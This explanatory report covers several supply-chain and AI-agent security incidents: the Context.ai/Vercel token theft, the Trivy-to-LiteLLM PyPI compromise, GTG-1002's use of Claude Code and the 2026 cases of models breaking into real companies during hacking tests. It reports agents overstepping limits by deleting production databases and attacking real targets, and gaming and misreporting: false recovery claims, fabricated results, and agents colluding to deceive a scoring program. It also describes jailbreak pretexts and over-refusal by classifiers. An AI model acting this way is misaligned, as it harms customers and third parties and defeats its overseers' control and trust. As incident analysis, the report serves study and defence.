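Context.ai noticed the intrusion in March. It hired the security company CrowdStrike, informed one customer and shut down the affected environment, which also ended the consumer product. Shutting down a server does not cancel tokens already copied from it. Context.ai learned only in April, partly through information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken tokens. Context.ai and Vercel both published their accounts on 19 April.

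Vercel and Context.ai stress different failures. Vercel traces the incident to a compromised outside tool. Context.ai replies that Vercel was not its customer and that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant broad permissions in its Workspace. Both accounts can be true, and a stricter control at either company could have stopped the attack.

### Which customer settings the attacker could read

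The settings were environment variables. Vercel let customers mark a variable as "sensitive", after which nobody could read its value back. Vercel told The Record it had no evidence the attacker had accessed any variables marked this way. But Trend Micro notes that the option was off by default, so customers had to switch it on for every secret.

Trend Micro also describes the unmarked variables as unencrypted in storage, although it quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, as saying that Vercel encrypts all of them. Vercel's bulletin supports Rauch, since it says the attacker decrypted the values. Encryption didn't protect the values because the attacker had reached a system that could decrypt them.

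Vercel first described the victims as a limited subset of customers and later found a small number of additional accounts, but has not published a total. Its wider search also found some compromised accounts that appeared unrelated to the incident. Vercel, GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket confirmed that nobody had altered the npm packages Vercel publishes. Altered packages could have spread the attack to far more companies. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

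Someone using the name of the criminal group ShinyHunters offered the stolen data for $2 million, according to The Hacker News (2026). Trend Micro treats the seller's claims as unverified and reports that known members of the group denied involvement.

The attacker may have reached other companies besides Vercel this way. According to Vercel's bulletin, the compromise of Context.ai's app potentially affected hundreds of users across many organisations.

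### When the Context.ai intrusion began

Trend Micro first dated the start of the Vercel breach to June 2024, which would have meant 22 months of undetected access. On 21 April it corrected the date to February 2026, about two months before disclosure, and withdrew its suggestion that the breach had exposed customers' secrets across the whole platform.

In the corrected account, malware called Lumma Stealer, which collects saved passwords and tokens, infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February. Trend Micro lists this as confirmed, citing the security company Hudson Rock, CyberScoop and Context.ai. Context.ai's statement of 19 April mentions only the March intrusion, so the February infection is a likely cause, but the evidence for it is somewhat weaker.

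It is also unclear when the stolen settings were first used. A Vercel customer reported that OpenAI had warned him on 10 April, nine days before Vercel told the public, about a leaked API key that he said existed only in Vercel. Trend Micro cautions that a single report does not prove that Vercel knew by then. If the customer is right, though, OpenAI's automatic warning reached him well before any notice from Vercel.

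### LiteLLM: a security scanner that could read the publishing keys

LiteLLM is open-source software that gives a program a single way to call many AI models. Trend Micro says it sits between developers and nearly every major model provider. A machine that runs LiteLLM therefore often holds keys to several AI services, along with any cloud and database keys the program needs.

The attack on LiteLLM started at Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, an open-source scanner that searches software for known weaknesses. In late February 2026, attackers exploited a mistake in Trivy's build pipeline and stole a privileged token. Aqua disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it acknowledges in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that the replacement was incomplete and left the attackers with some working credentials.

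OSV's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026) explains that when Aqua replaced its credentials, it did not revoke all the old ones at the same time, so the attacker could have used one that was still valid to read the new secrets. This goes beyond Cline's mistake of deleting the wrong token, because even a key that Aqua replaced correctly might have leaked again during the change.

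On 19 March the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also moved 76 of the 77 version labels on a component that runs Trivy in other projects' pipelines, so projects that selected one of those versions by its label got malicious code. The component stole secrets before running the normal scan, so users saw the output they expected. Aqua says it contained the attack in about three hours, but on 22 March the attacker published two more malicious versions and made internal Aqua repositories public.

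Aqua found no sign that the attack had reached its commercial products. It builds them in a separate system and adopts new Trivy code only after a delay and a review.

LiteLLM's pipeline used a scanner called Trivy to check LiteLLM's own code. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, identify three mistakes in this setup. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to a specific version, it ran all its steps in one shared environment, and it kept long-lived keys in that environment for publishing LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public registry for Python software, and to other stores. Trivy could therefore read the publishing keys as well as the code it needed to check.

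Dholakia and Jaff call this their present understanding. LiteLLM's earlier *Security Update* (2026) suggested that someone may have compromised a maintainer's PyPI account. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) supports the later explanation, attributing the release to an API token exposed through Trivy.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March the attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's pipeline, and soon added 1.82.8. Both versions contained malware that collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to an outside server. Trend Micro reports that a bug made the malware keep starting copies of itself until the machine crashed, which led to its discovery.

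### How long the altered packages stayed up

Reported exposure times range from about 40 minutes to about three hours. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, links to a download count by Daniel Hnyk that uses a 46-minute window. PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, and Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* (2026), a repost of a Snyk analysis, gives about three hours.

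PyPI's figure is the most reliable, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and published a timing for each stage. It recorded the first malware report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and the quarantine 1 hour and 12 minutes after that. A 40-minute exposure would mean that PyPI blocked the packages before anyone reported them. FutureSearch, which made the first report, was still posting findings nearly two hours after the upload, when its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) added that 1.82.7 was also compromised.

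The best window for checking a company's machines is longer than any of these. LiteLLM tells users to look at anything installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC. By 16:00, LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the files. Checking a few extra hours of logs takes little time, and missing an infected machine could be expensive.

### Downloads and confirmed victims

PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the altered versions, while Hnyk counted 46,996. PyPI's count is higher mostly because it covers a longer period. The rates, roughly 780 downloads a minute for PyPI and about 1,020 for Hnyk, are close enough to suggest that both measured the same thing.

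As with Cline 2.3.0, neither figure is the number of victims. A download to a temporary machine without any keys may expose almost nothing, while one to a developer's laptop could expose ten services. Datadog Security Labs advises assuming that every machine that installed an altered version lost all its credentials. That is sensible for the clean-up, but it doesn't show how many credentials the attacker received or used.

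Some accounts also report that at least 1,000 companies' SaaS environments were affected. Minimus' *Trivy v0.69.4 Software Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives this figure as an estimate for the whole Trivy campaign, which also hit tools from the security company Checkmarx, so it isn't a count of LiteLLM's victims.

A company's exposure depended largely on how it installed LiteLLM. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installs at the time fetched the latest version automatically. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the program and its components, were safe because the image specified exact versions. Hnyk also found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the altered versions. Some people could therefore have received the malware through another tool without choosing to install LiteLLM.

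Three days later, the same campaign altered telnyx, a Python package for telephone services. PyPI describes a cycle in which keys stolen from one group of developers let the attacker alter the next package.

### Who granted the access, and who knew about it

| | Drift | Context.ai | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who granted the access | Administrators at each customer, who connected Drift to Salesforce | A Vercel employee, using permissions that Vercel's settings allowed | LiteLLM's maintainers, whose pipeline gave every step the publishing keys |
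| How long the stolen keys worked | At least ten days, until the vendor revoked them on 20 August | Long enough to enter Vercel; neither company gives an end date | Probably up to five days between the theft and the malicious release |
| Whether the final victims knew the supplier | The companies did, but people named in their records may not have | Vercel's customers had no dealings with Context.ai | Some did not know they used LiteLLM, and few would have known that it used Trivy |

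Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls the Vercel case "in effect a double supply chain attack", because the attacker used Context.ai to reach Vercel and then used Vercel to reach its customers. A customer who asked Vercel for a list of its suppliers would probably not have found Context.ai on it, since Vercel had never bought anything from the company.

AI products tend to collect unusually broad access. An agent that works across a person's mail, calendar and files needs permission for each of them, so "Allow All" is a natural choice for the user. LiteLLM is useful because it brings many providers together, but that also puts their keys in one place. When one vendor holds many customers' keys, those customers share a single point of failure, as in the earlier example of 100 companies with one supplier. None of this is specific to AI. An ordinary chat tool with the same Salesforce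 tokens would have exposed the same records, and Trivy is not an AI product.

Employees can also add these products without a purchase, and the products may keep their access after employees stop using them. Trend Micro points out that OAuth tokens remain valid after a password change and that companies rarely review them after the first approval. It argues that every app with such a token is in effect a vendor and should get the same checks as other vendors.

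### What narrow scopes, short-lived keys and administrator consent would have changed

A token's scope is the range of actions it permits. Narrow scopes would have helped most against the theft from Drift and the takeover at Vercel. A website chatbot may need to look up an account or record an enquiry, but most companies probably have no reason to let it export every support case. At Vercel, a token that could only create documents would have let the attacker do much less than one with "Allow All" permissions. Narrow scopes would have helped less at LiteLLM, because even a key limited to that one package could have published an altered version. The scanner should not have had the key at all, and LiteLLM now plans to run its tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments.

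Short-lived keys would probably have stopped the LiteLLM release if the attacker stole the key days before using it. PyPI's Trusted Publishers system gives a pipeline a temporary key for each release, and LiteLLM has since adopted it. A malicious scanner running in the same job as the release might still have used such a key before it expired, so the separate environments matter too.

Short token lifetimes would have helped Drift's customers less. The attacker stole both access tokens and the refresh tokens that programs use to get new access tokens when the old ones expire, so shortening only the access tokens' lifetimes would have let the attacker keep renewing them. Even if both kinds had been short-lived, an attacker still inside Drift's systems could have stolen the new tokens.

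Administrator consent means that employees cannot connect an outside app until an administrator approves it. It could have stopped the Vercel attack at the start if the administrator had read the request and refused such broad access. It would not have helped most Drift customers, because their administrators had set up the connection themselves and had no reason to distrust it at the time. LiteLLM's users never saw a consent screen, because installing a package doesn't require one.

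A company can also limit which internet addresses can use a token. Salesloft says that all genuine Drift traffic comes from a published list of addresses, but much of the theft came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. A Salesforce system that accepted Drift's token only from the listed addresses would have rejected those requests. The attacker might have avoided this block by sending requests from Drift's AWS environment, but would then have had to carry out the theft on systems that Salesloft could monitor.

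## GTG-1002: a customer who directed Claude Code at other organisations

In September 2025 Anthropic found a group using Claude Code, through the group's own accounts, to break into other organisations. In the earlier incidents, attackers had targeted AI products that someone else was using. Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for people who misuse AI.

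According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. Some coverage confused targets with breaches. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, for example, opens by saying that Anthropic claimed at least 30 breaches.

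### How the operators misrepresented their purpose

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was taking part in defensive testing. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked ordinary, and left out the overall purpose.

A tester hired to probe a company's defences does much the same work as an intruder, but with the company's permission, which a model cannot verify from a prompt. The same pretext of authorised testing led to refusals in the Nx attack, so it does not always work. Anthropic does not say how many times Claude refused GTG-1002 before cooperating.

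### What people did and what the agent did

The operators built a program around Claude Code that kept track of each attack, handed tasks to several Claude agents and collected the results. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building this program was the hardest part and took the most human labour. The agents mostly used standard open-source security tools, connected through MCP servers.

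Once a person had entered a target, Claude mapped its systems and looked for weaknesses largely by itself. People decided whether to break in, whether to use stolen credentials, and which data to take. In its web summary of the report, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

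Anthropic's best-known claim is that AI carried out 80–90% of the "tactical work", meaning the steps of the intrusions themselves. It bases the figure on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests but gives no formula. The figure is not a success rate, since most of the targets apparently kept the group out, and it seems to exclude the work of building the program. In the web summary, the figure becomes 80–90% of "the campaign", a broader claim that is hard to reconcile with Klein's account. Klein's own estimate, that the work would have taken a team of about ten without AI, is easier to interpret.

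Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and occasionally made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its findings. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle has probably shrunk, because a group that Anthropic investigated in 2026 used a workflow that automatically retested its agents' findings.

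### The dispute over evidence

Security companies usually publish "indicators of compromise" with a report like this one. These are traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Anthropic published none. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, a commentary published on the University of Melbourne's website, points out that defenders therefore could not tell whether they had also been attacked.

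Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, told his followers that the report contained nothing they could act on and that existing defences already detect the techniques it describes. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign, but objected that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had to step in. According to a BleepingComputer article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Anthropic did not answer the outlet's requests for technical information.

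Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. That helps those organisations, but a smaller company outside the group had to rely on Anthropic to notice it among the targets and get in touch.

Beaumont's point about familiar techniques is consistent with Anthropic's account, which says that the tools were mostly standard and that the new element was how the group coordinated them. The complaint about evidence is stronger, because the report gives readers no way to check the number of intrusions, the attribution to China or the 80–90% figure. Anthropic also had to correct the summary the day after publication, changing the peak speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

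Later publications have added detail but little independent support. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) counts 30 techniques in the GTG-1002 campaign, using a public catalogue of attackers' methods, but this is the same company describing the same data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) does include indicators for several newer campaigns. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that a separate Microsoft investigation covers part of one of these campaigns, a Russia-linked operation against hotel Wi-Fi. That overlap makes Anthropic's investigations more credible in general, but no outside investigator appears to have publicly confirmed GTG-1002 itself.

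### Harm to organisations that are not customers

A company can limit the damage its own AI tools do by giving them narrow credentials, but it cannot restrict someone else's agent this way. GTG-1002's targets had no control over how the group set up Claude Code, and they could be attacked whether or not they had a contract with Anthropic. They depended on their own defences and on how well Anthropic supervised its customers.

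Such misuse can also contribute to conventional supply-chain attacks. In its September report, Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters who broke into a SaaS provider and then took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Banning AI tools in their own offices would not have protected those customers' data.

Each target sees only the part of an attack that reaches its own systems. Its logs may show a scan or a strange login, but not that the same accounts are targeting 29 other organisations. Anthropic could connect the requests across accounts, and it says that the sustained nature of the activity eventually triggered detection. In its study of banned accounts, Anthropic found that the more dangerous attackers stood out because they had built systems that chained the stages of an attack together with little human input. The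 number of techniques did little to distinguish attackers, since the least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20.

Anthropic sees what people ask of Claude, but not what they do with other models, and no vendor monitors a group that runs its own model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected a state-backed group to build something in-house, and suggested that GTG-1002 wanted to be noticed.

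### Limits on what an account can do

AI companies now restrict cyber functions much more than they did in 2025. They use classifiers, which are separate AI systems that examine requests and block those that look dangerous. In July 2026 Anthropic described classifiers on its Opus and Sonnet models that block both requests that almost always serve an attack and risky requests that defenders also make. For Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, Anthropic sets out four categories.

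| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, removal of stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving deeper into a network | Block, until Anthropic can better restrict access to known users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
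| Benign | Secure coding, patching, reading logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Claiming to be a security tester would not be enough on such a model, because the classifiers are meant to block penetration testing no matter who asks. Splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces could still help an attacker, particularly in the third category.

A genuine tester now has to prove their identity outside the conversation. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which the company revised in October, an organisation that wants fewer blocks must identify itself, describe its security work and attest to certain security controls. The programme has three tiers of access. Individuals can get only the lowest, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organisation for the highest. Access covers an organisation's own code and systems, so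 work on a customer's systems needs separate approval. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access.

OpenAI has taken a similar course with GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) classes as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI combines refusal training, classifiers around the model, and later analysis to find and disrupt attackers. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version is limited to defensive tasks such as reviewing code, with fuller access planned for trusted users.

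These controls have not ended misuse. The cyber cases in Anthropic's September report run from December 2025 to August 2026, and all involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or its sister model Mythos and points to their stronger safeguards. That is encouraging, but Fable 5 came out only in June, and the finding cannot cover any misuse that Anthropic did not detect.

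### How often the classifiers are wrong

Anthropic does not say, in its description of Fable 5's classifiers, how often they miss attacks or block harmless requests. It does acknowledge a deliberate "safety margin", in which the classifiers block requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

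Tech Jacks Solutions cites early data from Anthropic in which the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, handing the request to an older model. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of those cases were mistakes. In June, a pseudonymous tester, seconds0, put 120 harmless academic questions to Fable 5, and the classifiers blocked 43 of them (36%). The test was small and not specific to cybersecurity, and Anthropic may have adjusted the classifiers since.

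When attackers are rare, even a classifier with a low error rate can flag mostly innocent customers. Suppose a vendor has a million accounts, 100 of them malicious, and its classifier flags 95% of the malicious accounts and 1% of the innocent ones. It flags 95 attackers and 9,999 innocent customers, so fewer than one in 100 flagged accounts is malicious. Refusing a single request on that evidence may be tolerable, but banning the account would not be, so a person needs to review the flagged activity before a ban.

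### Bans and warnings to victims

After detecting GTG-1002, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. Anthropic does not say how long the group had been active before it was detected, or how many organisations it notified. Without a notification, a target that is not an Anthropic customer may have no way of learning that an AI agent was involved.

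Anthropic now routinely bans accounts for malicious cyber activity. It analysed 832 of the accounts it banned for this between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those with enough detail to study. A ban ends an attacker's access through that account, but it does not recover anything already stolen, and a determined group can return with another account.

Such a customer can also return through somebody else's account. Some attackers, like the thieves who took keys through LiteLLM, look for keys to AI services, which let them work at another company's expense and under its name. In its September report, Anthropic describes a hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed the requests in with those of the keys' owners. In another case, attackers used a victim's key against other organisations for about three weeks.

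The Cyber Verification Program partly addresses this. On its lowest tier, keys now expire after seven days, and customers must stop using them by 15 December 2026. An attacker who stole one key would have days instead of weeks to use it, but the rule does not cover accounts outside the program.

### What the controls cost customers

When someone steals a company's key and uses it in an attack, the company looks like the attacker to the vendor. If the vendor suspends the whole account, the company loses its coding agent and perhaps parts of its build pipeline. Cancelling only the stolen key would do less damage. There is little public evidence on wrongful suspensions. Anthropic publishes figures on enforcement and complaints under the EU's Digital Services Act, but only for certain features of Claude.ai.

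Refusals of legitimate work are much better documented. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes how Claude Code blocked a question about new configuration options in Git. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* reports similar problems among other users. OpenAI has warned that Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

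Customers cannot always tell in advance what a classifier will allow. Anthropic lists taking malware apart among Fable 5's benign uses, but its October page on the verification program warns that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis on its generally available models. Anthropic aims to answer applications to the program within seven business days, a long wait for a company responding to a break-in.

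Monitoring also conflicts with confidentiality. To spot an attack spread over many requests, the vendor has to keep those requests and sometimes have staff read them. Anthropic therefore requires data retention for the verification program and, by default, human review of flagged activity. Most customers with contracts under which Anthropic keeps none of their data cannot join on those terms. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, but this was not yet available in October.

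Retention affects security teams most, because their prompts may describe unfixed flaws. A vendor that stores such prompts for many companies becomes a more attractive target, much as Drift did by holding its customers' tokens. Letting a vendor retain prompts is probably still worthwhile for most companies, provided they know what it keeps, for how long and who can read it. Without retained data, Anthropic would have had great difficulty connecting GTG-1002's requests or working out whom to warn.

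## Damage without an outside attacker: Replit and the test incidents of 2026

In July 2025 an AI agent on the software platform Replit deleted a customer's production database, the live copy that an app depends on, after the customer told it not to change anything. In April 2026 a coding agent did similar damage to another small company. Later that year Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had broken into real organisations during security tests. No outsider had altered these agents, misled them or stolen a login to use them.

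### Replit: a freeze that existed only in the chat

On Replit, a user describes an app and an AI agent writes, runs and hosts it. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. The database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*.

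Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code and later found that it had erased the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that he had also told it not to change any code without permission. But the freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and the agent could still write to the live database. The data was therefore safe only as long as the model complied. Lemkin had some warning, since he wrote on X that Replit had been "constantly ignoring code freezes" before the deletion.

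Lemkin says the agent then made up reports and user data and told him recovery was impossible, according to SFist (2025). The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and also reverses database changes. Replit did recover the data, according to an article reposted as *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, but a customer who believed the agent might never have tried.

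Much of the press coverage quoted the agent's apology, in which it wrote that it had "panicked". The apology is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the cause. A log of the commands the agent ran would be more useful, but the public account comes mainly from Lemkin's posts and screenshots.

Thom's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* explains that Replit originally used a single database for both development and production. This made changes simple, but work on an unfinished feature could damage live data. Replit later gave development and production separate databases, starting with new apps. Its documentation now states that the agent cannot modify the production database.

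That is a much stronger protection than a freeze, because it does not depend on the model following an instruction. However, when a user publishes an app, Replit applies any structural changes the agent made in development, including deleted tables and columns, to the production database. An agent's mistake could therefore still destroy live data, but only after a person publishes the app.

### PocketOS: a token that could do more than its owner knew

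PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider.

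The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system for testing. When it ran into a credential that did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token for managing web domains and, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, had not realised how much else the token allowed.

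TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the systems around the model more than the model itself. Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, its tokens worked across test and production systems, and it kept the backups on the same volume as the data. Crane has an interest in blaming a supplier, and his own company left the token where the agent could read it, but other Railway customers could check these design choices. The Verge advises more caution about the agent's reasons, since part of that account comes from the chatbot itself.

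| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's task | Build an app, then leave it unchanged | A routine job in a test environment |
| How it reached live data | Development and production shared one database | It found a token that also worked in production |
| Main protection | An instruction in the chat | A separate test environment |
| Recovery | The platform could restore the data | The nearest backups were on the deleted volume |
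| Limit that would have helped | No write access to production | A token restricted to web domains, and backups stored elsewhere |

Replit's later fix would not have been enough for PocketOS, which already kept testing separate from production, because the token worked in both.

PocketOS first had to rebuild what it could by hand, although The Verge reports that the data was eventually recovered. Crane writes that some of his customers cannot operate without the software. These rental companies chose PocketOS but had no say in its use of Cursor, Claude or Railway.

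### Anthropic's models in a test environment with an open connection

Before releasing a model, AI developers test how well it can hack to learn which safeguards it needs. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. Developers switch off some safeguards for these tests to measure what the model can do without them. The protection then has to come from the test environment, which is normally cut off from the internet.

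On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic found the break-ins in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. The tests used environments from Irregular, an outside company that evaluates AI models. The prompt described the tests as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open.

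| Model | Outcome | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took credentials from one company and reached several hundred rows of its production data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 systems, then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company | Considered the possibility, but concluded that it was still in a simulation |
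| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The Mythos 5 case was a small supply-chain attack. The package was on PyPI for about an hour before the site's automatic checks removed it. One of the 15 systems belonged to the security company, which routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The model had not chosen this company as a target. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack, but it then concluded that the internet was simulated and did not reconsider.

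The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to look. The two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have tested for internet access beforehand, monitored the runs as they happened and read the logs more thoroughly.

Anthropic does not say how many of the 141,006 runs had a working connection, so the six runs do not give a failure rate for the models. Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident, so the total was not final.

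### OpenAI's agents and the test score

Anthropic began its review in response to the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The break-in happened in July 2026, while the agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), the cause differed from the cause in Anthropic's case. OpenAI had blocked its agents' internet access, but they got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

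Three outside researchers, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's technical report states that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems.

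Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that they were more likely to join in the longer they worked.

The agents were trying to get a passing score. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most had already obtained the correct answer to their task by cheating. But they had read that the scoring program would also check how they got the answer, so they kept looking for a way to deceive the program. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

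OpenAI describes the agents' search for solutions online as a main cause, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The second explanation better fits OpenAI's own finding that most agents already had their answers. The evidence for it is not conclusive, because the outside researchers depended on records supplied by OpenAI and analysed most of them with AI tools that they call often unreliable.

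Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. Others refused. One hesitated until another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. It accepted this as authorisation, although no person had given any.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, made repairs and resumed the tests two days later. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked the break-in to its own tests on 20 July.

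OpenAI also had a system that monitors agents' written reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI already knew about this incident when it improved its monitoring.

### Meta, Google and a shared test supplier

On 5 August Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who attributed the incident to a "misconfiguration by Irregular". Mann's source in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had also changed the hacked company's internal systems. According to IBM, Irregular said that the incident involved neither a sandbox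 escape nor a sophisticated attack, which would mean that a simple attack was enough to enter the company's systems.

Google confirmed in September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test by the cybersecurity firm Irregular in May. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that the model guessed a password at a company with the same name as a fictional one in the test. In the other two cases, it used credentials it found in public repositories.

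Google says that Gemini stopped by itself each time and did no harm. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), the company felt no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. That reasoning is hard to accept because, although stopping limited the damage, the model had already entered three companies' systems without permission, and the closed network meant to prevent this had failed.

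An Irregular spokesperson said Google's case came from the same problem that had affected other AI companies, ETV Bharat reports. Irregular informed those companies in late July and says it has fixed all the known issues. Anthropic, Meta and Google are competitors with their own security staff, yet all three were exposed through one supplier's test environments, like the 100 companies that share a supplier in the earlier example. The problem lasted from April or earlier until July.

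The three developers' accounts add up to seven breached organisations, not counting Anthropic's later incident. The true number could be lower, because Anthropic and Google both describe a real company that shared its name with a fictional target. If they used the same test, they may be describing the same company.

ETV Bharat also links OpenAI's breakouts to Irregular. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has had incidents involving Irregular but described them as separate from the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI ran the ExploitGym tests in its own environment, so better configuration at Irregular would not have prevented that breach.

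The breached companies, like the targets of GTG-1002, could be harmed without being customers of the AI developer. A review of their suppliers might not have identified Irregular or any of the models it was testing.

### Configuration errors, misunderstandings and the pursuit of a score

A configuration error let the models in Irregular's tests reach the internet, but much of what they did there was probably due to a misunderstanding. The models were told to attack without being given a list of permitted targets, and Claude was also wrongly told in its prompt that it had no internet access. Anthropic therefore considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

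This fairly describes how the incidents began, but four of the six runs involved Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was real and kept going. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic also accepts that Mythos 5 went further than it should have to publish its package, whatever it believed about its environment.

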